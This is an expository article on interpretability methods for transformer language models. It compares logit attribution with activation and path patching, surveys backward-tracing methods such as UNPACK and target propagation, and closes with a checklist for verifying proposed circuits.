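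A single wrong example lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average across the models and tasks tested, and by 58 in the worst case. In Qwen3-4B, 81 per cent of the answers that changed from right to wrong followed the operator in the altered example. Simple classifiers trained on the residual stream could detect both operators from the early and middle layers onwards, but the logit lens showed a strong preference for either one only in the late layers. Jiao and colleagues concluded that earlier components create the conflict and later ones resolve it, sometimes wrongly.

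The researchers wanted to find the heads that wrongly resolve the conflict between the two operators. If an early head copies information from the altered example into the stream, replacing its output with its output on the unaltered prompt removes the conflict, and the model answers correctly. Patching then gives the early head a large effect, although it never chose between the operators. Every head that helps bring in the wrong evidence would be a false positive for the same reason. Attribution leaves the conflict in place and measures what each head writes while both operators are present.

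Jiao and colleagues measured how much each head's contribution to the right operator, minus its contribution to the wrong one, fell when one example was altered. Most of the heads with the largest falls were in the late layers. Because the score is the difference in attribution between two matched prompts, it avoids the mismatch in reference points that affects attribution from a single run.

The argument is a sound criticism of total effects but a weaker one of patching in general. Path patching can hold later components at their original values, so replacing an early head's output no longer removes the conflict they respond to. The researchers did not run either kind of patching for comparison.

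Attribution has a matching weakness in this task. It assigns a late head that writes the wrong operator the same contribution whether the head computed it incorrectly from the evidence or passed it on from earlier heads. In Qwen3-4B, ablating early heads that were especially sensitive to the altered example lowered the scores of the leading late heads more than ablating random heads did. Part of the contribution attributed to the late heads therefore came from earlier in the model.

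Jiao and colleagues tested their choice of late heads by ablating five, eight or ten of them. In Qwen3-0.6B, accuracy on prompts with an altered example rose by up to 10.33 per cent relative to its previous level. In the other three models the gains were between 0.9 and 4.3 per cent, and four of those nine gains were no larger than their stated uncertainty. Ablating random heads lowered accuracy every time, so the selected heads seem to differ from the rest.

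But ablation can't confirm that these heads resolve the conflict. Ablating the sensitive early heads improved accuracy by up to 11.12 per cent, about as much as ablating the late ones. The test has the same limitation as patching, since accuracy can improve either because the model evaluates the evidence better or because it no longer receives the misleading part.

### Retrieval heads chosen by attribution

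Selecting heads by attribution worked much better in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*. The task was to answer a question from one relevant sentence in a long text, where the question and the sentence shared few words. A head may attend to "Eiffel Tower" in that sentence and write "Yuki", the name the question asks for.

The method splits a head's attributed contribution to the answer by the tokens the head reads from. It adds up the contributions from the relevant sentence and subtracts the average contribution from an equally long stretch of other text. In an invented example from the paper, a head contributes 4.7 from a 12-token sentence and 58.3 from the other 2,988 tokens. Those other tokens contribute an average of 0.23 per 12 tokens, so the head's score is 4.47. Ordinary attribution would give the head 63, most of it unrelated to finding the sentence.

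The researchers ablated the highest-scoring heads on 800 new questions by replacing each head's queries with a fixed average, so that the head could no longer direct its attention according to the content. In Qwen3-8B, a measure of how much the model's answer overlapped with the right one fell from 0.401 to 0.321 with five heads ablated and to zero with fifty. Ablating fifty heads chosen by an older method based on attention only reduced the measure to 0.292, and ablating random heads made little difference. Ablating the fifty highest-scoring heads brought the measure close to zero in five of the six models and to 0.077 in the sixth.

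The ablation also left the model's factual recall and arithmetic close to normal, so the model does not need these heads for every task. On a different test, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, ablating the fifty heads lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08.

The result could be circular, since removing heads that write the answer is bound to lower the answer's score. To address this, the researchers ablated the fifty heads with the most negative scores, which they describe as contributing to the answer mostly from other parts of the text. Performance hardly changed. This control is weaker than it seems, because a head can also get a negative score by writing against the answer when it reads the relevant sentence, as a copy-suppression head would, and removing such a head should not hurt performance. The fall in accuracy on the separate test is better evidence that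 the selected heads are useful.

Ablation confirmed that the heads matter as a group but did not confirm their ranking. When the researchers also ranked heads by activation patching, the two top-ten lists shared only two heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B, though this is still more overlap than chance would produce among hundreds of heads. Redundancy among these heads could explain why patching them one at a time missed most of them.

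Projecting onto the answer did not always help. A version of the score that used attention weights alone, with the same subtraction, did about as well in two models and better in Gemma-3-27B. There, ablating twenty heads chosen by attention lowered the measure to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for heads chosen by attribution.

### Depth, route and question

The retrieval test suited attribution because the researchers were looking for heads that write the answer, which can act directly on the logits. In Qwen3-8B, the highest scores from both methods were in the upper layers, though the two methods ranked individual heads differently. In Gemma-3-12B, the highest patching scores were again in the upper layers, but the highest attribution scores were spread from the first layer to the last.

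If both methods use the same token and the same pair of prompts, their scores should usually be closer for late components than for early ones, because a late component has fewer components after it that can respond to a patch.

However, a head's depth only roughly indicates whether it affects the logits directly or through later layers. The reader heads that Gao and Gao studied acted mainly through later layers in Qwen3-4B but directly on the logits in Llama-3.2-3B. Some attribution methods are designed to trace indirect effects without interventions, which could give early heads credit that a direct projection leaves out.

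A single rank correlation over the whole model combines components near the output, where the two methods should nearly agree, with early components, where there is little reason to expect agreement. Separate correlations for the last few layers and for the rest would be more useful. Poor agreement in the last layers would suggest a mismatch in tokens, reference points or normalisation, as seems likely in Skywork. If the methods disagree only in the early layers, indirect effects are the expected cause.

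## Tracing contributions back through earlier layers without interventions

In the toy model with heads A, B and C, direct logit attribution gave head A no credit, although B depended on what A wrote. B computes its output from the residual stream, which at that point is a sum of earlier outputs. A researcher can therefore divide B's contribution among the earlier components, including A, and repeat the step until all the credit reaches the token embeddings.

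One ordinary forward pass supplies all the activations needed to trace contributions back through earlier layers. But heads and MLPs are nonlinear, so there are several ways to divide their outputs among their inputs, and the results can differ a great deal.

### One step back through an attention head

*Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) describes one such method, UNPACK. It divides a head's credit among the positions the head reads from, then divides each position's share among the earlier components that influenced the attention score there.

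Suppose that a name mover head contributes 3.0 (an invented number) to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" after the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The head's output is a weighted sum of vectors copied from earlier positions, so its contribution can be divided among those positions.

| Position | Attention weight | Contribution per unit of attention | Credit |
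|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 0.7 | 5 | 3.5 |
| First "John" | 0.1 | −5 | −0.5 |
| All others | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

This split is exact as long as the attention weights stay fixed. The next step is to explain the weights themselves. Each comes from a score, the dot product of the query at "to" with the key at the earlier position. With the normalisation scale frozen, the query is linear in the stream at "to", so the score is a sum over the components that wrote there. Suppose that the score for "John" is 2, with −4 coming from the S-inhibition heads and 6 from everything else. Dividing the credit of −0.5 in proportion gives

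S-inhibition heads: −0.5 × (−4 / 2) = +1.0

everything else: −0.5 × (6 / 2) = −1.5

The S-inhibition heads get positive credit for reducing the attention to "John", even if they write nothing along the answer direction.

The query is one of three routes into a head. Components that wrote at "John" also affect the score through the key and what the head copies through the value. Each route accounts for the whole −0.5, so counting all three in full would triple the credit. UNPACK gives each route a third of the credit, which leaves the S-inhibition heads with 0.33 from this step.

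Dividing a score in proportion doesn't quite fit softmax, because attention weights depend only on the differences between scores. Under the rule as Chen and colleagues write it, a component that raises every score equally can still get credit, although it changes no attention weight. The rule also traces only attention that occurred, so it misses attention that a head prevented. If the S-inhibition heads had reduced the weight on "John" to zero, no credit would pass back to them through that position.

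### Damping terms that nearly cancel

Dividing by a small total can greatly inflate credit. If the score for "John" were 0.2, the sum of −4 and 4.2, the S-inhibition heads would get a credit of 10, more than three times the name mover's whole contribution. Further steps back could multiply the inflated credit again.

Chen and colleagues therefore set a minimum size for the divisor. If the parts are r₁, r₂ and so on, each part's share is rᵢ / D, where D has the sign of the total and the size

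|D| = max(|r₁ + r₂ + …|, β × (|r₁| + |r₂| + …))

They use β = 0.8. With parts of −4 and 6, the total is 2 but the minimum is 8. The S-inhibition heads' credit falls from 1.0 to 0.25 before it is divided among the three routes, and the credit for everything else shrinks from −1.5 to −0.375. The two credits now sum to −0.125, so three quarters of the original −0.5 is lost.

Without damping, UNPACK did no better than chance on ten indirect-object prompts, giving the right name more credit than the second mention of the subject on only five. With β at 0.2 or above, the right name got more credit than either mention of the subject on every prompt. Its share of all positive credit rose from 22 per cent at β = 0.2 to 42 per cent at β = 2. The ranking of the names is therefore fairly robust, but the size of each share depends on β, which the researcher chooses.

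Damping is also strongest where components oppose each other, as in erasure and copy suppression. Those are cases where a researcher would most want to know how much each side contributed.

### UNPACK on the indirect-object circuit

Chen and colleagues tested whether UNPACK could recover three connections that Wang and colleagues had found by path patching in GPT-2 small. On each of 100 prompts, they started from a head in the circuit instead of the output and ranked the earlier heads by their credit through the expected route.

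| Connection | Route | Median rank of the best-placed expected head | Share of traces in which one appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition to name movers | Query | 1 | 100% |
| Duplicate-token to S-inhibition | Value | 1 | 95% |
| Induction to S-inhibition | Value | 2 | 96% |
| Previous-token to induction | Key | 3 | 98% |

The method recovered all three connections, counting the two sources of the S-inhibition signal as one. This improves on direct attribution. With the three routes combined, the expected heads still had median ranks between 2 and 4.

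However, the rankings left out MLPs and the heads of layer 0. Two of the three duplicate-token heads are in layer 0, so only head 3.0 could represent that class. One of the two omitted duplicate-token heads, 0.1, had the largest effect when Wang and colleagues removed heads from the circuit. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that MLPs and early heads build up large scores because so many paths pass through them, and say they cannot yet pick out the important ones without a prior hypothesis.

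The researchers also traced credit from the output back to the words of the prompt, using six versions of the rules. Three versions followed queries, keys and values. The best of these ranked the right name first on 97 per cent of the prompts, and the other two did so on 51 and 64 per cent. Those two failed mainly because they ranked a marker at the start of the text, which absorbs spare attention, above the name. The three versions that followed only keys ranked the name first on at most 21 per cent. When the marker was left out of the ranking, the versions that followed queries, keys and values reached 98 or 99 per cent, and the keys-only versions reached 38 to 58 per cent. The researchers chose the 97 per cent version for later experiments based on these prompts, where they already knew the circuit.

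Ranking the right name first is also an easy test, since the name movers copy that name directly. A method could pass it and still trace the earlier steps wrongly. To separate copying from suppression, Chen and colleagues measured how much credit each mention of the subject got for promoting the subject. The first mention got 22.2 per cent and the second got 7.3 per cent. In control sentences with three different names, the name in the second mention's place got 23.9 per cent for promoting itself and 8.7 per cent for promoting another name. Repeating the name therefore removed nearly all the credit that copying would give it, as the proposed circuit predicts.

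The right name also ranked first on 76 per cent of prompts in Pythia-160M and on every prompt in four larger Pythia models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. In all five models, the first mention of the subject got more credit than the second. Chen and colleagues did not compare these results with a separately mapped circuit, so the results show that the pattern recurs but not that the traced routes are correct.

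### What the knockout tests checked

Chen and colleagues call UNPACK "non-interventional", but they used interventions to test the scores it relies on. In the same five Pythia models, they scored how strongly each component influenced later attention heads and later MLPs. They then subtracted a component's output from the input of all later attention layers, or of all later MLPs, and measured how much worse the model predicted ordinary text.

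Within a layer, the rank correlation between components' scores and the damage from removing them averaged 0.72 to 0.86 for attention and 0.86 to 0.96 for MLPs. These correlations are high, but the researchers chose about five components per layer to cover the range of scores, and a high correlation is easier to get that way than among components with similar scores. A component that writes a long vector may also score highly and do much damage when removed, whatever information it carries.

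The knockouts measured a component's overall influence on later layers. They didn't test the rules that pass credit backwards, so they don't show whether a third of a head's credit belongs to its query or whether damping discards the right amount.

### Carrying the answer direction backwards

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, carry a direction back through the layers instead of amounts of credit. They start with the correct token's unembedding vector and, at each layer, add a term for how that layer would turn a vector in its input into a change in the correct token's logit. A component's score is the dot product of its output with the direction at that point, so it includes both direct and indirect routes to the logit.

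The method scores every component with one forward pass and one backward pass. On a question-answering dataset with long passages, it took 129 seconds in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compared with 5,371 seconds for activation patching. The method resembles an ordinary gradient calculation but uses different rules where the model multiplies two quantities or applies a nonlinear function.

Llama's MLP neurons multiply a gate, which controls how active the neuron is, by a second number that carries content. If the gate is 3 and the content is 4, the output is 12. Setting either one to zero removes the full 12, so giving each full credit would count the output twice. Jantsch and colleagues therefore give each factor half the credit. For attention, they give half to the values and a quarter each to the queries and keys.

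Giving each of the two factors half the credit makes the shares add up to their product of 12, but so would any other split that sums to one. An equal split also differs from what an ablation measures, because setting either factor to zero removes all 12.

The gate also applies the curved function SiLU, which turns an input of −2 into −0.24. Jantsch and colleagues treat the function as multiplication by the ratio of output to input, here 0.12. UNPACK uses the same rule for the activation functions in its models. But the slope of SiLU at −2 is −0.09, so a small increase in the input lowers the output, whereas the ratio implies an increase. The slope describes small changes, while the ratio is exact for a change from −2 to 0, so the choice of reference point matters at every neuron. If a patch moves the input from −2 to −1, the output falls by 0.03, and the ratio gives the wrong sign.

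For queries and keys, target propagation uses the derivative of the softmax function. A component that raises every attention score equally therefore gets no credit, which avoids one weakness of UNPACK's rule. However, the credit no longer adds up exactly to the logit.

### How closely target propagation matches patching

Jantsch and colleagues compared their scores with exact activation patching for all 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 200 indirect-object samples. The ordinary correlation was 0.80, and the two methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads. Among heads with a clear patching effect, the rank correlation was 0.905 and the two methods gave the same sign for every head.

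Over all 1,024 heads, the rank correlation was only 0.39. This matters less than it seems, because about 900 of the heads had negligible patching effects and their order is largely noise. However, the 0.905 figure applies only to heads that patching has already identified as important. Someone who ran only target propagation wouldn't know which part of the ranking to trust, though the overlap in the top 20 suggests starting with the highest-ranked heads.

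The researchers warn that their method misses suppressing heads, such as the negative name movers, because it explains a single logit. The warning applies most clearly to heads that help by lowering the wrong name's logit, since they can leave the right name's logit unchanged. But a negative name mover lowers the right name's logit directly, so it should get a negative score. Using the logit difference as the starting direction would include both kinds of head.

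The results also depend heavily on how the method divides credit. Jantsch and colleagues ranked Llama's components under different splits, then set either the top-ranked components or all the others to zero. A good ranking should ruin the prediction in the first case and preserve it in the second. They combined the two results into one score, where higher is better. On the indirect-object task, it varied as follows with the split inside the MLPs:

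| Credit to the gate | Credit to the content | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 144 |
| 90% | 10% | 153 |
| 50% | 50% | 88 |
| 0% | 100% | 45 |

The even split was far from the best here but close to the best for tracing the sentiment of film reviews back to their words. The researchers keep it as a default and suggest adapting the split to the task. Choosing a better split would require ablations, at least on a sample of the task.

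### Earlier methods with fixed attention

Two earlier methods avoided most of these choices by not explaining the attention weights. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALTI-Logit, which splits each attention layer's contribution to a logit by position, then estimates how much of each input word the vector at that position contains. In the paper's example, two positions add 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". The word "upon" makes up half of the vector at the first position and a quarter at the second, so "upon" gets 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6. ALTI-Logit's explanations matched the words that determine grammatical agreement better than gradients or deleting words did. Ferrando and colleagues ran no interventions inside the model, and they recommend using ALTI-Logit for debugging alongside other methods.

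In *Information Flow Routes*, Ferrando and Voita (2024) worked back from the output and kept only the most important connections. They measured importance by how close each vector is to the sum it joins. This measure gives no negative scores, so it doesn't distinguish helpful heads from harmful ones. Their method took 5 seconds on the indirect-object task, compared with 8 minutes for an automated patching method. It found most of the known circuit, along with several general-purpose heads. Those extra heads disappeared from the results when they subtracted the importance of heads on sentences with three different names.

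Ferrando and Voita's own comparison depends on the choice of contrasting prompts, although they present their method as less dependent on that choice than patching is. When the model had to complete a year with one later than the start year, the important heads hardly changed if the start year ended in 01 but changed clearly if it ended in 00. In later tests by Jantsch and colleagues on the indirect-object task in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, keeping the components that information flow routes ranked highest preserved the prediction barely better than keeping random ones.

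### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs apply backward tracing to smaller units than heads. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained sparse features to replace a model's MLPs. These features are units that are active on few tokens and often have a recognisable meaning. For a given prompt, they froze the attention patterns and normalisation scales and added an error term wherever the replacement differed from the original. Each feature's input is then an exact sum of contributions from earlier features, words and error terms. The full graph of these contributions is too large to read, so they kept only the parts that most influenced the output.

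The frozen model gives exactly the original model's output on that prompt, but the error terms guarantee this whether or not the features describe the computation well. Without the error terms, the best replacement for an 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original in only half of the test cases. To check the graphs, Ameisen and colleagues changed features and compared the effects on other features and the output with the graph's predictions. They describe the results as "generally qualitatively consistent", with some deviations. The *circuit-tracer* software library, which builds these graphs, includes the same kind of intervention.

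A graph computed with frozen attention patterns leaves out what determines where heads attend. When the model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the word "National" had little influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it mainly affects where heads attend. On the indirect-object task, such a graph could show information flowing from "Mary" to the output, but not why the model copied "Mary" instead of "John".

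### What a single run cannot check

All of these methods can produce a result without an intervention, but none of their rules can be justified without one. The table shows how each method handles the nonlinear parts of the model and what its results were compared with.

| Method | Attention weights | MLPs | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | Fixed | Direct contribution only | Grammatical evidence and the known indirect-object circuit |
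| Information flow routes | Fixed | One connection per layer | Circuits found by patching |
| Attribution graphs | Fixed | Replaced by trained features | Interventions on features |
| UNPACK | Explained through queries and keys | Ratio of output to input | A circuit found by patching, and knockouts |
| Target propagation | Explained through the softmax derivative | Ratio for the gate, credit split evenly | Ablations and exact patching |

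A single run gives one value for each activation. Many rules fit those values equally well but predict different outputs if an activation changes. In the gate and content example, the run gives 3 × 4 = 12, which is compatible with any division of the 12 between the two. We need a second run, with the gate or the content changed, to see how the output depends on each.

Checking that the credits add up doesn't show whether the attribution is right either. UNPACK's credits add up best without damping, but that is the setting where it failed on the indirect-object task. Target propagation's credits don't add up exactly, yet they agree well with patching on the heads that matter most.

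The same limit applies to the settings. Chen and colleagues could tell that following keys alone was inadequate because they already knew which connections to expect. Someone studying an unfamiliar task would have six sets of paths from the same run and no comparable reason to prefer one. Experience with known circuits helps, but all the evidence on UNPACK's paths so far comes from one task with short, regular sentences. Chen and colleagues say the method shows what the model computed, not what it would compute after a change.

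Backward tracing is still useful for deciding what to patch. In a typical trace of GPT-2 small, UNPACK attributed the strongest influence on the induction heads' queries to duplicate-token heads, and it found this connection in every trace. The connection is not one of the three that Wang and colleagues described, and Chen and colleagues left it for later work. Path patching from head 3.0 to the queries of induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 would test the connection with a few extra runs per prompt.

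## What agreement or disagreement between the two methods shows

When attribution and patching are applied to every component of a proposed circuit and their results mostly match, the match supports the circuit only if the results could have differed. Where arithmetic guarantees a match, the results would also match for a wrong circuit.

### Matches that had to happen

The two methods are simplest to compare on neurons in the last MLP, because no later component can respond to a patch there. The patch's effect must equal the difference between the neuron's two attributed contributions, apart from rescaling, so the comparison tests the measurements and shows almost nothing about the circuit. A match confirms that the code works and that both measurements cover the same tokens. A large mismatch usually points to an error in one of the two measurements, as seems likely for the last MLP of the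 Skywork reward model.

When a patch is applied earlier in the model, every later component could respond to it, so a match between the two methods is informative. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) make this precise in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*. For a set of heads, they add up the change in attributed contribution between two kinds of prompt and call the total F. If later responses and rescaling alter the effect of an intervention by at most ε, then patching the set changes the output by an amount within ε of F. The amount of the difference between the prompts that ablating the set removes is also within ε of F. They stress that a small ε is an extra assumption, which doesn't follow from the residual stream being a sum. A measured match is evidence for that assumption, and therefore that the heads act on the output directly.

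Agreement between the two methods can count against a proposed circuit. In GPT-2 small, the proposed role of the S-inhibition heads is to redirect later heads, which implies a small attributed contribution and a large patching effect. The mismatch between the two numbers therefore supports this account, and a match would have been a problem for it. Confidence in a circuit should rise when a result fits the circuit and would be surprising if the circuit were wrong, whether or not the two methods give the same number.

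### How much a second method adds

In an example with invented numbers, a researcher starts out thinking a proposed circuit is as likely to be right as wrong, so the odds are 1:1. Patching gives a result that is three times as likely if the circuit is right as if it is wrong, which raises the odds to 3:1, a probability of 75 per cent. Attribution then gives a result that is four times as likely if the circuit is right.

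The two ratios multiply if the results are independent, meaning that once we know whether the circuit is right, the patching result doesn't help predict the attribution result. The odds are then 12:1, a probability of about 92 per cent. If attribution only repeats patching, the patching result fully determines the attribution result, and the probability stays at 75 per cent. Most real cases lie in between. For example, if the patching result made the attribution result fairly likely, the second ratio might be 1.5 instead of 4, which gives odds of 4.5:1 and a probability of about 82 per cent.

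An independent test can also lower the probability that the circuit is right. Suppose the attribution result had an 80 per cent chance of appearing if the circuit was right and a 20 per cent chance if it was wrong. If the result did not appear, the odds that the circuit was right would fall from 3:1 to 3:4, or 43 per cent. A test that merely repeats patching cannot lower the probability in this way, so passing it provides no evidence for the circuit.

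The same reasoning applies to other methods for finding circuits. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library that lets users check a circuit found by one algorithm against one found by another. Three of its six best-tested algorithms are variants of attribution patching, so agreement among those three should add less evidence than agreement between one of them and ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and reruns the model.

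### What the two methods share

Attribution and patching are usually not fully independent, because researchers apply them to the same prompts, with the same score and the same division of the model into components. A mistake in any of these affects both methods.

The choice of prompts can matter a great deal. Li and colleagues gave Pythia-410M long strings of two symbols, varied how many of each there were, and looked for the heads that made the model's preferred answer depend on the count. They chose sets of eight heads using strings with the symbols in one order, then tested them on strings in another order. The scores ranged from −0.84 to 0.89, where 1 means that patching the heads fully reproduces the effect of changing the count and 0 means that it does no better than leaving the model alone. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites similar evidence that paraphrasing the prompts markedly changes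 the circuits found by one gradient-based method.

Testing on new prompts can provide a check that applying a second method to the old prompts can't. Li and colleagues also used only symbols to select eight heads, then ablated those heads while the model judged which of two claims was supported by more written reports. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 when random heads from the same layers were ablated.

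Both methods also share a choice of score. If both explain the difference between "Mary" and "John", a head that raises the two names equally gets zero from each method. Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several measures, since each takes little computation once the model has run, and consider the evidence stronger when they all agree. Accuracy is a poor choice for small effects. As *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) points out, accuracy can't show further damage once it reaches its floor, and is coarse near its ceiling.

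Both methods also depend on how the model is divided into components. Suppose that half the neurons in an MLP layer add 2 to the score and the other half subtract 2, and that both halves change sign on the corrupted prompt. The layer's total output along the answer direction is zero on both prompts, so attribution by layer misses both contributions. Patching the whole layer may have no effect either, although both halves respond strongly to the prompt. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, argue that researchers should treat the unit of explanation as a hypothesis and test it against larger and smaller units.

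### Four outcomes and their causes

The table lists the four combinations of results for a single component. "High" and "low" are relative to other components in the same model.

| Attribution | Patching | Likely causes | Earlier case | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Writes the answer directly, or writes part of it and also acts through later components | Layer 13 MLP in Gemma 2B | Patch the direct path only |
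| High | Low | Self-repair, erasure, rescaling, or the same write on every prompt | Name mover 9.9 in GPT-2 small | Freeze later components, then recompute the scale |
| Low | High | Acts through later components, acts from another position, changes only the scale, or matters for every output | Head L24 H18 in Chinchilla | Patch the direct path only, with the scale recomputed |
| Low | Low | Plays no part, does the same on both prompts, or belongs to a redundant group | Backup head 10.10 in GPT-2 small | Patch a group |

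When attribution and patching both give a component a high score, patching only the direct path shows how much of its effect does not depend on later components. If the direct effect is close to the total effect, later components either do not respond or respond in ways that cancel out. Freezing only some of the later components can distinguish these two cases.

High attribution with a low patching effect has more possible causes, and the order of the tests matters. The easiest test, which comes first, is to subtract the component's attribution on the contrasting prompt from its attribution on the original prompt. If little remains, the component writes much the same thing on both prompts, as L0H2 does in GELU-4L. If a large difference remains, the researcher can repeat the patch with all later components frozen and the scale recomputed. If an effect now appears, later components must have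 been offsetting it through self-repair or erasure. If the effect is still small, the remaining possible cause is rescaling, and fixing the scale should restore the effect. With all later components frozen and the scale fixed, the patching effect must exactly equal the difference in attribution. Any gap is due to an error in the code or a mismatch in tokens.

For a component with low attribution and a high patching effect, the researcher patches the direct path and recomputes the scale. An effect near zero means that the component works through later components, which further path patching can find. If the direct effect is clear but disappears when the scale is held fixed, the component acts through the scale, like the confidence neurons. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) used path patching for a related purpose in a transformer that classifies particle jets.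 Zero ablation had shown which heads were important, but not which carried useful information independently and which mattered only in combination with others.

None of these patches can identify a component that the model needs for every output. Identifying one requires a control, such as the passages of ordinary prose that Saha Roy used to find general-purpose heads in Qwen3-14B.

### Components that both methods miss

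Agreement between the two methods is most misleading when both give low values. Suppose that ten heads each add 0.15 logits to the score, and that the other nine compensate when any one of them is patched. Each head has a small attributed contribution and a patching effect of about zero, so a researcher would probably drop all ten, even though together they supply 1.5 logits.

A dormant backup head is even harder to find. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that such a head and an irrelevant one can have identical activations, gradients and ablation effects in the intact model, so no score computed from those quantities can separate them. The difference appears only when another component fails. In the paper's tests on GPT-2 small, removing the three name movers raised the backup heads' combined contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times the summed damage of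 removing each alone.

The paper's own method ablates each head twice, once with the name movers in place and once without them, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows. A ranking scores 1 if it puts every known backup above every other head, and 0.5 is chance. The best ranking from the intact model scored 0.665, and ranking by growth scored 0.941. However, the researcher has to know beforehand which heads to remove. Removing other groups of three heads that did similar damage lowered the score to 0.40. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 487,344 possible groups of three, so trying them all is hardly practical.

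Group ablation has revealed redundancy elsewhere. In models trained to sort, *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) found a group of components that changed accuracy by an average of 3.1 per cent when they were removed one at a time and 43.8 per cent when they were removed together. Neuroscientists make the same comparison. In a mouse experiment described by Hu and colleagues, activity in a brain region that prepares movements recovered quickly after researchers silenced the region in one hemisphere, but not when they silenced it in both.

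### A transformer that classifies elliptic curves

Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, applied both attribution and patching to a model small enough that each method might have provided a close check on the other. The model has two layers and classifies elliptic curves, which have equations of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, as rank 0 or rank 1. A curve's rank is the number of independent rational points of infinite order it has. The model's input is a list of 128 numbers called Frobenius traces. The trace for a prime p depends on how many points the curve has modulo p.

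The model is correct about 99 per cent of the time. Konda argues that neurons in its last MLP compute the Mestre-Nagao sum, a known rule of thumb that estimates the rank by adding the traces with weights proportional to log(p)/p. The best evidence comes from a regression, in which the weights that one important neuron gives to the primes have a rank correlation of 0.997 with the weights in the rule.

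Attribution assigned the last MLP a contribution 3.2 times as large as the first MLP's and 7.5 times as large as a single attention head's. Patching replaced the whole residual stream at one position at a time, so it scored positions rather than components, and the two results could not contradict each other. Patching at the last layer had an effect only at the position the classifier reads. If the patch came after that layer, this result was guaranteed, because nothing could carry a change from any other position to the classifier.

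Konda also ablated one neuron, N405. Its output weight favours rank 0 and its activation is never negative, so removing its output should lower the score for rank 0. The score fell by 0.026. Because N405 is in the last MLP, this result confirms the sign convention, as Konda intended, but adds no evidence for the circuit.

The patching results do allow a riskier test of the proposed rule, which compares the weights it gives the traces with the effects of patching their positions. The rule gives the trace for 11 about twice the weight of the trace for 31. Traces can be larger for larger primes, but even after allowing for their maximum size, 11 should matter slightly more than 31. But 31 had the largest patching effect of any position, at 0.034, while 11 was below 0.01 and outside the top ten. Konda takes this as a sign that attention is a poor guide to causal importance, because the model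 attends strongly to 11 and hardly at all to 31.

The same result also seems to conflict with the proposed rule, but the placement of the patch may explain this. If the patch came after the first layer, that layer's heads had already copied the traces they attend to, so the patch could affect only what the second layer read. Primes that receive a lot of attention in the first layer would then seem unimportant. Patching the inputs before the first layer would show whether the conflict is real. The neurons may also combine in a way that departs from the rule, since only three of the five most discriminating neurons for rank 0 match it closely.

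### Checking a proposed circuit

Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory patching, which changes one component at a time to find candidates, from confirmatory patching, which changes many at once to test a hypothesis. In a check that uses both methods, attribution fits into the exploratory stage.

1. Before measuring anything, write down each component's expected sign, the position where it writes and the route by which its output reaches the logits. Hu and colleagues recommend predicting what should stay the same as well. Patching an S-inhibition head, for example, should change where the name movers attend but not how they copy.

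2. Attribute the score on contrasting prompts and subtract, so that both methods have the same reference point. In Konda's model, the five neurons with the largest output weights together separated the two ranks no better than chance, so large weights alone would have been a bad guide.

3. Add up the circuit's share of the change in the logit difference. By the bound that Li and colleagues derive, a share of 160 per cent is as far off as a share of 40 per cent. Keep the positive and negative contributions separate, because a circuit can nearly match the full score while leaving out the negative heads, as the smaller indirect-object circuit did. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem. They also advise judging the share against the circuit's size, since recovering 80 per cent of performance with 1 per cent of the components is more impressive than 90 per cent with 10 per cent.

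4. Patch where the predictions are risky. Early components with a predicted indirect route come first, and neurons in the last MLP can wait. For the confirmatory test, replace everything outside the circuit with values from corrupted prompts and see whether the behaviour survives. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest narrow changes to the prompt while exploring, and a wide range of prompts at this stage that varies everything the circuit is supposed to handle. Some of those prompts should be new, and random sets of components of the same size should go through the same test.

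5. Report every mismatch, along with the prompts, the score, the positions and the replacement values. The last of these is easy to leave out, but Seth and colleagues note that a different kind of ablation can reverse the ranking of methods for finding circuits. If no test explains a mismatch, the component's role is still unknown, and it should stay on the list with that label.
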